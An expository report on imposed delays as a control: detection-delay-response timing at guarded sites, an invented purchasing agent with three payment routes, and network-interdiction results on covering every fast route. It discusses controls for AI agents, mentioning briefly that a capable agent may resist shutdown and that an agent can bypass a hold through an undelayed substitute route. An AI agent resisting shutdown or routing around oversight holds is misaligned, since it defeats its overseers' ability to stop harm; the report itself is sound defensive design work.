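# Imposed delays, substitute routes and the need to cover every fast path to an outcome

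## What an imposed delay is for

An imposed delay is a waiting time that someone other than the agent puts between the start of an action and its effect. An agent here is anyone or anything that acts, such as a burglar, an employee or a computer program. *Holdup Delay Locks* describes a safe lock that makes the user wait between 4 and 30 minutes, usually 15, after dialling the combination. The user then has two or three minutes to make the last turn of the dial, and must dial and wait again if they miss it. The manager can still open the safe, and so can a robber who has forced the combination from the manager, provided the robber is willing to wait in the shop.

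Whoever writes a ban has to decide beforehand that an action is never acceptable, and the ban then blocks honest uses along with dishonest ones. A delay postpones that decision by letting the action go ahead later unless someone notices it and stops it. This differs from requiring approval for each action, because a delayed action still happens if nobody reviews it. Delays therefore take little effort to run, since ordinary cases need no one's attention, but they depend on someone attending to the unusual ones.

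### Detection, delay and response

Much of the thinking about delay comes from people who guard buildings, especially nuclear sites. A handbook from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, divides the protection of such a site into detection, delay and response. *Access Delay*, a chapter of the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, explains that a site can rarely keep enough guards to post some at every asset, so it needs something to hold up a detected intruder until guards arrive.

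How much delay is enough depends on how long the guards take. Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010), a set of training slides from the American nuclear weapons laboratory, draws the matter as two bars on one time line. The intruder's bar runs until the task is complete. The defenders' bar starts at the first alarm, continues while someone works out what the alarm means, and ends when the guards interrupt the intruder. The defenders win if their bar ends first. In symbols, let $t_d$ be the moment of detection, $t_o$ the moment of the outcome, and $R$ the response time, meaning the time people need to notice the alarm, decide what to do and stop the outcome. The condition is

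$$t_o - t_d \ge R.$$

The security writer Winn Schwartau calculates the police response time for a jewellery shop with no barrier behind its window. The alarm registers the breaking glass within about a second. Calling the police takes 20 seconds, the police take another 20 to analyse the call and 20 more to dispatch a car, and the drive takes one to four minutes. The total is between two and five minutes, so robbers who leave in less than two will be gone before the police arrive. To change that, the shop can slow the robbers down or get the police there faster.

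Only delay after detection counts toward the condition. As a later set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2024) puts it, "There is no delay without detection." If a wall takes an hour to cut through and a sensor on its outer face trips when the cutting starts, the guards have an hour to respond. If the only sensor is on the inner face, the hour has passed before they set out, and the wall has gained them no time. *Intrusion Detection Misconception* (Betts, 1990) made this a rule for building security, under which a layer's delay counts only if the intruder is detected before breaching that layer.

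An unwatched delay can still deter people from trying, and many businesses advertise their delay locks for that reason. But deterrence is hard to rely on. According to Sandia's 2010 slides, it is impossible to measure, and *Holdup Delay Locks* warns that a badly used lock can raise the risk, since anyone can get at the contents during the grace period if the staff are not paying attention.

A delay also doesn't help if nobody acts during it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, recounts the death of a man caught in a Massachusetts station escalator. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him and a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed. A delay meets the timing condition on paper when $R$ is a realistic estimate of how long people will take to act, which may be much longer than the time they need.

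### A purchasing agent with three ways to pay

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A company has a software agent buy its supplies. The agent can send money out by bank transfer or card, which each take 5 minutes, or as a supplier refund, which takes 2 hours. Staff need 6 hours to react to a payment that looks wrong, and the company cannot get money back once it has left.

Suppose at first that transfers are the only way out, and the company puts a 24-hour hold on them. If an alert reaches staff as soon as the agent queues a transfer, they have a full day for a six-hour job. If the alert goes out only at hour 20, they have about four hours left, which is two hours too few. If there is no alert and someone checks the queue once a day, a transfer queued just after Monday's check won't be seen until Tuesday's, when the hold is about to end. To guarantee staff six hours after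 the check, the company would need a hold of about 30 hours, the gap between checks plus the response time. A long wait before the check makes it more likely that somebody looks at all, but none of that time counts towards the six hours.

Now suppose the agent can use all three ways of paying, and staff get an alert as soon as it starts any payment, but the hold still applies only to transfers.

| Way of paying | Time without a hold | Time with the company's hold | Extra delay needed to reach 6 hours |
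|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | 5 minutes | 24 hours 5 minutes | 5 hours 55 minutes |
| Card | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 hours 55 minutes |
| Supplier refund | 2 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours |

Money can still leave by card in 5 minutes. The hold on transfers is about 18 hours longer than the staff need, but that extra time does not delay card payments.

A few definitions make the company's mistake easier to state. The *outcome* is the change that the delay is meant to hold back, however it comes about. Here it is money leaving the company. A *route* is a sequence of actions that ends in the outcome, and the purchasing agent has three. A card payment is a *substitute route* for a transfer because it reaches the same outcome without passing through the delayed action. A *gate* is any point at which somebody or something holds, checks or refuses an action or an effect, such as the hold on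 transfers. *Coverage* means that every route that would otherwise be faster than the response time is delayed enough to take at least that long. The last column of the table shows what coverage would require of this company. Routes that are already slow enough, such as a cheque that takes three days to clear, would need no added delay.

How the company words the outcome matters a lot. If it had written "an unauthorised bank transfer", its hold would have covered that outcome completely, but the money would still have gone out by card.

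Burglary ratings for safes openly allow the same gap. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), the American standard behind the UL label, has testers attack "the door and front face" for class TL-30 and "the door and body" for class TL-30X6. A manufacturer's guide, American Security Safes' *What Level of Protection Is Right for You?*, explains that a TL-30 door must resist tools such as drills, saws and cutting wheels for 30 minutes of net working time, which excludes pauses. Entry means opening the door or making a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face. The retailer Safe and Vault Store says that a TL-30X6 safe must resist attack for 30 minutes on each side, and that testers study the safe's blueprints for weak points before they start.

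A TL-30 rating doesn't certify how long the back of a safe will resist attack, though the back may be strong, since construction standards also cover the body. A buyer whose guards are twenty minutes away can rely on the rating if a burglar attacks the door, but has no certified figure if the burglar turns the safe around and attacks the back. Under Betts's rule, a layer's delay is limited to that of its quickest component, so a safe that takes 30 minutes to breach from the front and 10 from the back provides only 10 minutes of delay.

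Guards of nuclear sites treat the timing condition and the coverage condition together. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides on physical protection systems, lists "delay after detection" and "balanced delay" next to each other among its principles. In the 2010 Sandia slides, balance means comparable protection along all possible paths. Auditors can check a real site for this balance.

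### Why people want delays for AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that can use tools to take actions such as spending money, changing files and sending messages, as well as producing text. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out the current expert view of how to manage such systems. One of the ten principles in its companion report on agents is interruptibility: at any stage, operators must be able to halt an agent safely, redirect it or undo what it has done, and the agent must not be able to disable the controls they use. The report gives three reasons: some actions are irreversible, errors compound from one step to the next, and a sufficiently capable agent may resist shutdown. Halting an agent does not undo its effects, so whoever controls the environment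 it runs in is also responsible for undoing them where necessary.

Bengio and colleagues write that one alternative, having a person approve every action, becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of action. They also report approval fatigue, which AI companies have described in their own products, where people who see many confirmation prompts start to click through them without reading. They propose placing human decisions at chosen points, according to the risk and reversibility of the action.

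The Consensus prescribes no waiting times, but its two observations together make a case for them. If people cannot approve every action beforehand, they will have to catch some in progress, and the right to stop an agent at any point is of little use if the action takes five minutes and people need six hours to respond. Perez describes an extreme case in which an agent liquidates an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Perez notes that a stop command that arrives seconds late may come after the harm. Unwinding the trades afterwards is slow, costly and incomplete.

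Regulators can't change the physics of braking, but as Perez points out, they can limit trains' speed and set the spacing between them so that trains can stop in time. A hold on an agent's payments works the same way. The company can't get its staff to react in five minutes, so it delays the payments long enough for a six-hour response to be in time. The case for a delay is strongest when nobody can undo the effect. If a company can reverse a payment cheaply next week, it has less reason to hold it today.

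Lack of time is only one reason people fail to stop an AI system that does harm. Perez had two language models independently classify about 1,400 recorded incidents, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where someone might have stopped an informational, economic or societal harm but didn't, people mostly had some practical means of stopping the system but no clear legal or institutional authority to use it. For physical harms and agentic systems, they mostly lacked the technical ability. An imposed delay can help with a lack of technical ability by keeping an action stoppable for longer, but it does nothing about missing authority. The figures are rough because language models classified the incidents, but the distinction seems right, and it limits what any delay can achieve.

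Perez also observes that an agentic system may run in several places at once, so halting it at one site leaves it running at another. The purchasing agent's card payment raises the same problem, which leads to the strict claim that a delay gains nothing unless it covers every route. "Every route" has to mean every route faster than the response time, as the three-day cheque shows. The claim that partial coverage gains nothing looks right for the purchasing agent if that agent knows about all three ways of paying, has no preference among them, and can move as much money by card as by transfer. If the card had a low limit, or the agent had never tried it, the hold on transfers might well save the company some money. The claim therefore needs to be tested, both on whether it follows from the structure of the routes and on whether agents that meet a delay on one route really do move to another.

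## Why the fastest undelayed route decides

The strict claim that a delay gains nothing unless it covers every route is partly arithmetic, and a small model of routes is enough to check that part. In the model, the claim is nearly right, but partial coverage can bring some gains.

### Time to outcome

Think of the agent's options as a graph, meaning a set of points with arrows between them. Each point is a situation, such as "invoice approved" or "refund agreed", and each arrow is a step from one situation to the next. A route is then a chain of arrows from the start to the outcome. Step $a$ takes time $c_a$ on its own, and the defender may add an imposed delay $d_a$, which is zero for any step left alone. The time to outcome is the time of the quickest route $P$:

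$$T(d)=\min_{P}\ \sum_{a\in P}(c_a+d_a).$$

The clock starts when the alert reaches the staff, because only delay after detection counts.

Suppose the defender delays some routes and leaves at least one alone. Let $Q$ be the fastest route that contains no delayed step. $Q$ takes exactly as long as it did before. Since $T(d)$ is the smallest time over all routes, including $Q$, it can't be larger than the time $Q$ takes:

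$$T(d)\le\sum_{a\in Q}c_a.$$

The delays don't appear on the right-hand side, so making them longer doesn't raise the bound. The company could hold transfers for a year, or forbid them, without changing it. If $Q$ was already as fast as any other route, the delays have no effect.

Suppose the company can put a 6-hour hold, as long as the staff's response time, on any of the purchasing agent's three routes. Three routes are few enough to check every combination of holds.

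| Ways with a 6-hour hold | Transfer | Card | Refund | Time to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 min | 5 min | 2 h | 5 min |
| Transfer | 6 h 5 min | 5 min | 2 h | 5 min |
| Card | 5 min | 6 h 5 min | 2 h | 5 min |
| Refund | 5 min | 5 min | 8 h | 5 min |
| Transfer and refund | 6 h 5 min | 5 min | 8 h | 5 min |
| Card and refund | 5 min | 6 h 5 min | 8 h | 5 min |
| Transfer and card | 6 h 5 min | 6 h 5 min | 2 h | 2 h |
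| All three | 6 h 5 min | 6 h 5 min | 8 h | 6 h 5 min |

Staff get their six hours only if the company holds all three. No single hold has any effect, because transfers and card payments tie for fastest and slowing one leaves the other. Yeh (2026), in *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction*, gives the same situation in a network of six points, where two routes of two steps tie for shortest and a third route has three steps. The two short routes share no intermediate point, so a defender who can obstruct only one such point can't lengthen the trip. Yeh also shows that the number of tied shortest routes can grow exponentially with the size of the network, because an agent can follow one route to a shared point and then continue along another. A defender who delays one fastest route may therefore leave thousands of others that are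 just as fast.

Holding transfers and cards but not refunds raises the time to outcome from 5 minutes to 2 hours. This doesn't help if staff always take 6 hours to respond, but response times vary. If staff respond within 2 hours one time in ten, the two holds let them stop about one bad payment in ten. Partial coverage can therefore help when it includes all of the fastest routes, but the fastest route left undelayed limits the gain.

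### Which steps need a delay

With $R$ for the response time, coverage means that $T(d)\ge R$. Checking each route soon becomes impractical, because a process with ten stages and two ways of doing each has 20 steps but 1,024 routes. It is easier to work with steps, using a *cut*, which is a set of steps such that every route passes through at least one of them. If every step in a cut carries a delay of at least $R$, then every route takes at least $R$. The defender doesn't need to know which route the agent will choose, or how long the rest of that route takes.

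This is sufficient but often more than necessary. The set only has to include at least one step from each route faster than $R$. The delays can also be shorter, because the routes already take some time without them. If the fastest undelayed route through step $a$ takes $s_a$, then delaying that step by $R-s_a$ makes every route through it take at least $R$. In the purchasing agent example, this gives the extra delays the company needed for coverage.

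Suppose the company now rebuilds its payment system so that all money leaves through one final release step, which takes a minute. The three routes then take 6 minutes, 6 minutes and 2 hours 1 minute. A 6-hour hold on the release step raises these times to 6 hours 6 minutes, 6 hours 6 minutes and 8 hours 1 minute. The release step is a cut, so one hold replaces three, and 5 hours 54 minutes would have been long enough. However, refunds now wait about two hours longer than they need to. The arrangement works only as long as every payment goes through the release step, and a graph showing this doesn't guarantee that it is true of the company's systems.

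### Cutting only the fast routes

If the defender is willing to delay every route, including the slow ones, the smallest cut is easy to find. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson proved in the 1950s that the largest flow a network can carry equals the capacity of its smallest cut. When every step counts the same, the smallest number of steps that cuts every route therefore equals the largest number of routes that share no step. Standard algorithms find both numbers quickly, even in large networks. They also work when some holds are more of a nuisance than others and the defender wants the cut with the least total nuisance.

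But the smallest cut of this kind may be wasteful. If the company could also pay by any of a hundred paper procedures, each taking three days and sharing no step with the others, an ordinary cut would need 103 holds. A hundred of those would slow down payments that the staff could have caught anyway. Cutting only the routes that take less than six hours would need three holds.

Computer scientists call this second problem the *length-bounded cut*. They usually state it for steps of equal length: find the fewest steps whose removal leaves no route with at most $L$ steps. Removing a step represents a delay long enough to push any route through it past the limit. *Length-Bounded Cuts* (2019) sets out how much harder this is than the ordinary version. The problem is NP-hard even for a limit of four steps, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size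 of the network, and most computer scientists think none exists. Lee (2016), in *Improved Hardness for Cut, Interdiction, and Firefighter Problems*, notes that there is an efficient exact method for routes of up to three steps in undirected networks.

For example, suppose a job has three stages in a row, each with a quick method that takes one hour and a slow one that takes two, and the staff need five hours for the whole job. The agent beats them if it uses the slow method at most once. Every such route uses at least two of the three quick steps, so any two of these routes share a quick step. In the ordinary problem, if every two routes shared a step, removing some single step would cut them all. Here, one blocked step is not enough, because the agent can use the slow method at that stage and still finish in four hours, so the company has to block two quick methods.

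The gap between the two numbers can be much larger than that. According to *On Polynomial-Time Combinatorial Algorithms for Maximum L-Bounded Flow* (2019), in some networks of $n$ points the smallest length-bounded cut is about $n^{2/3}$ times the largest corresponding flow. For a thousand points, $n^{2/3}$ is 100. *On Algorithms for L-bounded Cut Problem* (2017) describes the known approximation algorithms as substantially weaker than those for many other cut problems, and the best guarantee for cutting steps in a general network is also on the order of $n^{2/3}$ times the optimum.

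Lee's result makes it unlikely that anyone will do much better. Assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved hypothesis that many such results rely on, no efficient method can guarantee an answer within any constant factor of the best one. This holds even if the method may both remove too many steps and leave routes that are too short, each by a constant factor.

These results are less discouraging for defenders than they sound, because they describe the worst case and concern only the search for the optimal set of delays. Checking a proposed set is easy, since any route-planning algorithm can compute the fastest remaining route, which the defender can then compare with $R$. *Parameterized complexity of length-bounded cuts and multi-cuts* (2015) also gives an efficient search method for networks of small tree-depth, which roughly means networks that contain no long paths. A company's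 payment procedures may well form such a network. A defender who can't find the optimal set can always use an ordinary cut, which gives coverage but adds some unnecessary waiting.

### Spending a limited amount of delay

So far the defender has had a target time and has looked for the least costly way to reach it. The defender may instead have a limited budget for delays and want to increase the time to outcome as much as possible. Operations researchers have studied this second problem since the 1970s as *shortest-path interdiction*. The interdictor lengthens or removes steps, and the evader then takes the shortest remaining route. In this example, the company is the interdictor and the purchasing agent is the evader.

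The oldest version of the problem is also the easiest to solve. In *Maximizing the minimum source-sink path subject to a budget constraint*, Fulkerson and Harding (1977) let the interdictor lengthen each step by any amount, at a cost proportional to the added length. They showed that the best plan can be found by solving a minimum-cost flow problem, which computers do efficiently. According to Yeh, the solution makes a family of routes tie for shortest across a minimum cut.

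In the purchasing agent example, suppose an hour of hold is equally burdensome on all three ways of paying. At first, each hour is best split equally between transfers and cards, which adds half an hour to the time to outcome. After 3 hours 50 minutes of hold in total, transfers and cards both take 2 hours, the same as refunds. From then on, the company has to delay all three together, and each hour of hold adds 20 minutes. It reaches the six-hour target after 15 hours 50 minutes of hold in total. The 24-hour hold that the company originally put on transfers was longer than that total and did not delay the outcome at all.

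Real delays often come as a yes or no, because a system either has a particular hold or doesn't. Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, treated this version, in which the interdictor destroys a step or increases its length by a fixed amount. In Yeh's restatement, the problem is

$$\max_{x\in X}\ \min_{y\in Y}\ \sum_{a}(c_a+d_a x_a)\,y_a.$$

Here $x_a$ is 1 if the interdictor delays step $a$ and 0 if not, and $X$ contains every choice of delays that the budget allows. Similarly, $y_a$ is 1 if the evader's route uses step $a$ and 0 if not, and $Y$ contains all the routes. The order of the two operations matters because the interdictor moves first and the evader picks a route knowing where the delays are. The interdictor therefore has to judge each plan by the evader's best reply to it.

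A formula with one optimisation inside another is awkward to compute, and Israeli and Wood's approach turns it into a single one. Give every point $i$ in the network a label $\pi_i$, starting from 0 at the start, and require for every step from $i$ to $j$ that

$$\pi_j\le \pi_i+c_{ij}+d_{ij}x_{ij}.$$

If these inequalities hold, adding them up along any route shows that the outcome's label is no larger than the time that route takes. The earliest possible arrival times satisfy the inequalities, so the outcome's largest possible label is exactly $T$. The interdictor can then choose the delays and labels together to maximize the outcome's label.

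The labels also serve as a checkable proof of coverage. If a defender produces labels that satisfy every inequality and give the outcome a label of at least $R$, then every route takes at least $R$. An auditor can confirm this by checking each step once, without listing any routes.

The problem becomes hard when delays are yes-or-no rather than adjustable. Croella, Furini and colleagues (2026) report in *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* that flow methods solve the adjustable version, while the yes-or-no version is NP-hard even if the interdictor can never cut the evader off completely. The yes-or-no version is closely related to the length-bounded cut. Lee treats them as one problem with the roles of budget and length exchanged, and the result about constant factors applies to both. A defender who can choose how long each hold lasts,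 and whose costs grow roughly in proportion to its length, therefore has a much easier planning problem than one who can only switch fixed holds on and off.

Some of the difficulty is present even in very simple networks. Suppose the process is a chain of stages, each with an instant method and a slower backup. Blocking the instant method at a stage uses part of the defender's budget and adds the backup's time to the process. Choosing which stages to block within the budget is then the knapsack problem, the standard puzzle of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, which is NP-hard. Busam, Schäfer and Ruzika (2020), in *The two player shortest path network interdiction problem*, point out that interdiction is hard even on series-parallel networks, which are built by repeatedly joining smaller pieces end to end or side by side. Their algorithm follows the same steps, adding the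 times of pieces joined end to end and taking the smaller time for pieces joined side by side. At each join, it tries every way of dividing the budget between the two pieces. This works well as long as the budget and the step times are not enormous numbers.

*Solving Min-Max Problems with Applications to Games* (Andersson, 2008) describes a contrasting case that applies to the purchasing agent's card limit. Suppose the company wants to limit the largest single payment that can get through. A route can then carry only as much as its step with the lowest limit. With a budget of $k$ removals, this problem is easy. The company picks a threshold, ignores every step that can't carry more than that amount, and checks whether $k$ removals would cut what remains, which is an ordinary cut problem. It then adjusts the threshold and repeats. This method doesn't work for time, because time adds up along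 a route, so whether a step matters depends on the other steps around it.

In practice, researchers solve many interdiction problems of useful size. Yeh found provably best plans for the main part of a related defence model on all 18 of the smaller test grids, 17 of them in under ten seconds. On the larger grids, the plans were good but not proven best. Croella and colleagues studied a version with many starting points and destinations, and modelled removing a step as a very long delay. The delay must be at least as long as the detour it is meant to force, or the evader will wait it out, but a far longer delay slows the calculation. With carefully chosen delays, they solved 190 of 229 test cases within half an hour each, compared with 52 when they used one large value everywhere.

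The observation about detours also applies to the company. As long as refunds remain available and take two hours, holding transfers and cards for 1 hour 55 minutes has the same effect as banning them permanently.

### Delays side by side and delays in a row

In the table of eight combinations, the first hold achieves nothing and the last achieves a great deal. Zhou, Jiang and Shen (2026), in *Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction*, worked out when this happens in general. Write $T(A)$ for the time to outcome when the defender delays the steps in set $A$. The function is *supermodular* if, for any two sets of delays,

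$$T(A)+T(B)\le T(A\cup B)+T(A\cap B).$$

This inequality means that a delay adds at least as much when other delays are already in place as it does without them. If the inequality is reversed, the function is *submodular*, and each delay adds no more than it would on its own.

Which of these holds depends on the loops in the network, ignoring which way the arrows point. Two steps on a loop run in the same sense if a walk round it follows both arrows forwards or both backwards, and in opposite senses otherwise. Zhou and colleagues prove that $T$ is supermodular for all possible step times, starts and destinations exactly when any two steps that the defender can delay and that share a loop run in opposite senses, and submodular exactly when they always run in the same sense. Steps on two parallel routes run in opposite senses, because a walk round the loop goes out along one route and back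 along the other, while two steps in a row on the same route run in the same sense.

The purchasing agent's three ways of paying are parallel, so the delays reinforce each other. A hold on cards gains no time by itself, 1 hour 55 minutes if transfers are already on hold, and 6 hours if transfers and refunds both are. A hold on refunds gains no time by itself or with only one of the other holds, but gains 4 hours 5 minutes with both. To check the inequality, let $A$ be the holds on transfers and cards and $B$ the hold on refunds. The left-hand side is $120+5=125$ minutes and the right-hand side is $365+5=370$ minutes.

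Delays can be placed on successive steps of one route. Suppose the company has cancelled its cards but still allows refunds, which take 120 minutes. A transfer has two steps, drafting and release, which together take 5 minutes, and the company can put a 90-minute hold on each. One hold raises the time to outcome from 5 minutes to 95. With both holds, a transfer would take 185 minutes, but a refund would still take 120, so the second hold adds only 25 minutes. Without refunds, each hold would add the full 90. Returns diminish here because the alternative route limits how much delays on the first route can achieve.

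Many real networks contain both arrangements, so neither rule holds for all step times. For example, if the company could delay refunds as well as the two transfer steps, the transfer steps would run in the same direction around the loop and refunds would run in the opposite direction. Zhou and colleagues give less restrictive conditions for series-parallel networks whose step times the defender knows. One of them nearly restates the proof above. If none of the steps the defender can delay is on the original fastest route, no combination of delays changes the time to outcome.

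Because parallel delays reinforce each other, testing them one at a time can make each look useless. A company that tries holds on transfers, cards and refunds separately, for a month each, will see no change in how fast money can leave and conclude that none of the three is worth having. A planner who starts with no holds and keeps adding whichever brings the largest immediate gain has no basis for choosing the first, since all three gains are zero. Removing holds one at a time misleads in the opposite direction. With all three in place, the time to outcome is 6 hours 5 minutes. Dropping the hold on either cards or transfers returns it to 5 minutes, so each of those holds seems responsible for the whole gain. Dropping the hold on refunds reduces it to 2 hours, so that hold seems responsible for about two thirds of the gain. The three holds produce the gain together, but whichever one the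 company adds last will appear to have produced most of it.

Supermodularity can also speed up the computation. Zhou and colleagues used it on a related problem, in which the interdictor disturbs supplies and demands in a network instead of delaying steps. They found the best plan for the road network of Austin, which has 7,388 points, in less than 300 seconds, while a leading general-purpose solver reached its one-hour limit on a network of 1,603 points.

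### Outcomes that need several steps together

A route through a graph is a sequence of steps, but some outcomes require several steps that can happen at the same time. For example, before the purchasing agent can pay a new supplier by transfer, it might need a supplier record, which takes 10 minutes to set up, and a purchase order, which takes 30. It can work on both at once, and the transfer then takes 5 minutes, so the total is $\max(10,30)+5=35$ minutes.

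Security analysts describe such cases with *attack trees*, diagrams that break an attack down into the steps it needs and the alternatives it allows. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) computes the time of the fastest attack by taking the minimum over alternatives, the maximum over parts that run in parallel, and the sum over parts that must follow each other. In an example from *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* (2021), three steps that take 2, 3 and 4 units of time and must happen in that order take 9 in total. That paper also notes that a security operations centre is interested in the gap between the fastest workable attack and its own average response time, which is the same comparison that underlies coverage.

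When several steps are all necessary, the defender needs to delay only one of them. The outcome takes at least as long as each required step, whether their times combine as a maximum or a sum, so if any one step takes at least $R$, the outcome does too. A 6-hour hold on new supplier records makes the first transfer to a new supplier take $\max(370,30)+5=375$ minutes, or 6 hours 15 minutes, without any delay to the purchase order.

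However, a short delay on a required step may not delay the outcome. A 20-minute hold on supplier records gives $\max(30,30)+5$, which is still 35 minutes, because the agent was going to wait for the purchase order anyway. *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary’s Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) studies this kind of problem for larger projects, such as a weapons programme whose manager wants to finish as soon as possible while an interdictor with a limited budget delays some of the tasks. It builds on PERT, a scheduling method that finds the chain of dependent tasks that determines the finishing date. Tasks off that chain have some slack, so delaying one of them postpones the finish only if the delay exceeds its slack.

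For a delay on one step to be enough, every fast route to the outcome must also require that step. A transfer to a new supplier requires a supplier record, but if the agent can pay the same supplier by card without one, the fastest route again determines the time, and the money leaves in 5 minutes. Each fast route therefore needs a sufficient delay on at least one of its required steps. A sufficient delay on a step that all the routes require, such as the release step that every payment shared, covers them all.

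### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that the defender knows every route and the minimum time each step takes, and that the agent always takes the fastest route. The guarantee from coverage depends only on the first assumption, because if every route takes at least $R$, the guarantee holds whichever one the agent picks. But a single route missing from the graph can undo it, so as agents become more capable, unknown routes are a more serious worry than how the agent chooses among known ones.

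The other half of the argument, that delays leave the agent as fast as its best undelayed route, assumes that the agent knows about that route and is willing to use it. How often this holds for people and programs is an empirical question. $T$ is the earliest that the outcome can arrive, so a defender who plans around it is cautiously assuming that the agent will take the fastest route.

Researchers have partly relaxed both assumptions. *Shortest Path Network Interdiction with Asymmetric Information* lets the interdictor and the evader know different things about the network, and finds better plans than a model that gives both the same information. Ketkov and Prokopyev (2018), in *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information*, consider repeated rounds in which the interdictor blocks a few steps it knows about, the evader sees the blocks and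 travels, and the interdictor learns of any new steps the evader used. Earlier work had shown that if the evader always takes the shortest open route, an interdictor who blocks the most damaging known steps each round eventually does as well as one who knew the whole network from the start.

Ketkov and Prokopyev found that an evader who plans ahead can do better than one who always takes the shortest open route, because using a fast route reveals it. On several classes of artificial networks, their planning method gave the evader a shorter total route length. So in a repeated setting, if a fast route doesn't appear in the record, that is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

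## How coverage is checked at guarded sites and in blockchain upgrades

Missing one route can undo the guarantee that coverage gives, so anyone who relies on it needs a way to check that the list of routes is complete. Security analysts at nuclear sites and auditors of blockchain systems do this routinely. The analysts list the ways an intruder could reach a target, and the auditors list the ways an operator could change a program that holds customers' money.

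### Listing the ways into a building

Analysts at guarded sites start with an adversary sequence diagram. The International Training Course's *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, a Sandia lesson for people who protect nuclear sites, explains how to draw one. The analyst divides the site into areas nested around the target, such as the grounds, a building and a room. A protection layer separates each area from the next, and the analyst lists everything in that layer that an intruder could get through or over, including walls, ducts and tunnels as well as doors and gates. The analyst gives each item its own figures for detection and delay. A path into the site uses one item from each layer.

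The lesson's sample facility has six layers, containing 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 items, which makes 72 ways in. A thief also has to get out, perhaps by a different way, so there are $72^2$ or 5,184 complete paths. The analyst only has to describe the 13 items to cover all of them.

In real buildings, each layer does not always fully surround the next. In one variation on the sample facility, the innermost enclosure shares a wall with the main part of the building, so an intruder who goes through that wall never enters the room in between. The analyst adds the wall to the diagram as a "jump" that skips a layer. The wall adds 18 ways in, and an analyst who assumed that every path crosses every layer would miss them.

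Analysts also simplify by merging items that have identical protection and dropping layers that offer very little protection. Some doors are closer together than others, but analysts usually use either the average or the minimum distance between layers. The minimum is safer, since an average can make the quickest path look slower than it is.

### The last detection that still helps

After drawing the diagram, the analyst works out how likely the guards are to arrive in time on each path. The International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) defines the *critical detection point* as the last point on a path where detection still leaves the guards enough time to get there. An alarm after that point may help the police investigate, but it won't stop the theft.

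Guards need 5 minutes to reach a hypothetical storeroom. An intruder has to climb a fence, get in through a door or a window, and cut open a cage.

| Detection point | Chance of detection | Time left if using the door | Time left if using the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 50% | 8 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Door or window | 80% | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Cage | 90% | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

For an intruder who uses the door, the critical detection point is the door. The chance that both the fence sensor and the door sensor miss the intruder is $0.5\times0.2=0.1$, so the guards have a 90% chance of arriving in time. The cage has the best sensor, but it doesn't improve this chance because detection there comes too late for the guards to arrive in time.

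For an intruder who uses the window, the critical detection point is the fence, and the chance falls to 50%. The window has the same sensor as the door but takes two minutes less to get through, so an alarm there comes a minute too late.

The course calls this chance the *probability of interruption* and scores a site by its worst path, so the storeroom scores 50%. A door that took an hour to break down wouldn't improve the score, but window bars that held for two minutes would raise it to 90%.

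This calculation is a simplified form of a method called EASI, short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, designed it to run on a hand-held programmable calculator. The full method allows for alarms that never reach the guards, and for uncertainty in how long the intruder and the guards will take:

$$P_I=\sum_i P_C\,P_{D_i}\,P_{R_i}\prod_{j<i}(1-P_{D_j}).$$

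Here $P_{D_i}$ is the chance of detection at point $i$, $P_C$ is the chance that the alarm gets through, and $P_{R_i}$ is the chance that guards alerted at point $i$ arrive in time. The product at the end is the chance that every earlier point missed the intruder. Each term is therefore the chance that point $i$ is the first to detect the intruder and the guards then arrive in time.

Suppose 95% of the storeroom's alarms reach the guards. Suppose also that the guards' margin, meaning the time left minus their response time, has a standard deviation of one minute. An alarm at the door gives an expected margin of one minute, so the guards arrive in time after about 84% of the door alarms that reach them. The probability of interruption is then about 80% for the door and 46% for the window. The simpler calculation overstated the door's score by ten points. About six of those points come from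 treating an alarm at the door as certain to be early enough, and four from assuming that every alarm reaches the guards.

For a real site, an analyst can use software that calculates the probability for every path in the diagram and ranks the paths, starting with the most vulnerable. The course's program includes typical figures for common sensors and barriers, but the course requires analysts to replace these with figures for their own site.

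### Balanced protection

The storeroom's door and window are out of balance. Wyss (2009), in *Quantifying the Degree of Balance in Physical Protection Systems*, warns against "tightly-locked doors but wide-open windows". In a balanced system, the guards' chance of success on the one or two weakest paths shouldn't be dramatically lower than on the next few.

When Wyss was writing, there was no accepted way to calculate balance, so analysts judged it from the figures for the weakest several paths. Wyss points out that if they averaged the guards' chance of success over all paths instead, an analyst could raise the average by listing more paths that no intruder would choose. The storeroom's average is 70%. If the analyst adds eight ways through a thick wall, each with a 99% chance of interruption, the average rises to 93%, although the window is as weak as before.

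A plain average is also misleading in the purchasing agent example. With only a 24-hour hold on transfers, the three ways of paying take an average of 8 hours 43 minutes, which is longer than the 6 hours staff need to respond. But the agent can still pay by card in 5 minutes.

One remedy is to average only the few weakest paths. The US Department of Energy's security policy at the time averaged over six attack scenarios, and Wyss warned that the result could change significantly if the number were four or twenty. Wyss preferred weights that shrink steadily, such as

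$$w_k=\alpha(1-\alpha)^{k-1}$$

for the $k$-th weakest path. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, each path counts half as much as the one before it. Scaled to add up to one, these weights give the storeroom 63% with two paths and 72% with the eight extra ones. Adding eighty more leaves the score at 72%. This method still rewards padding the list a little, but the reward soon runs out.

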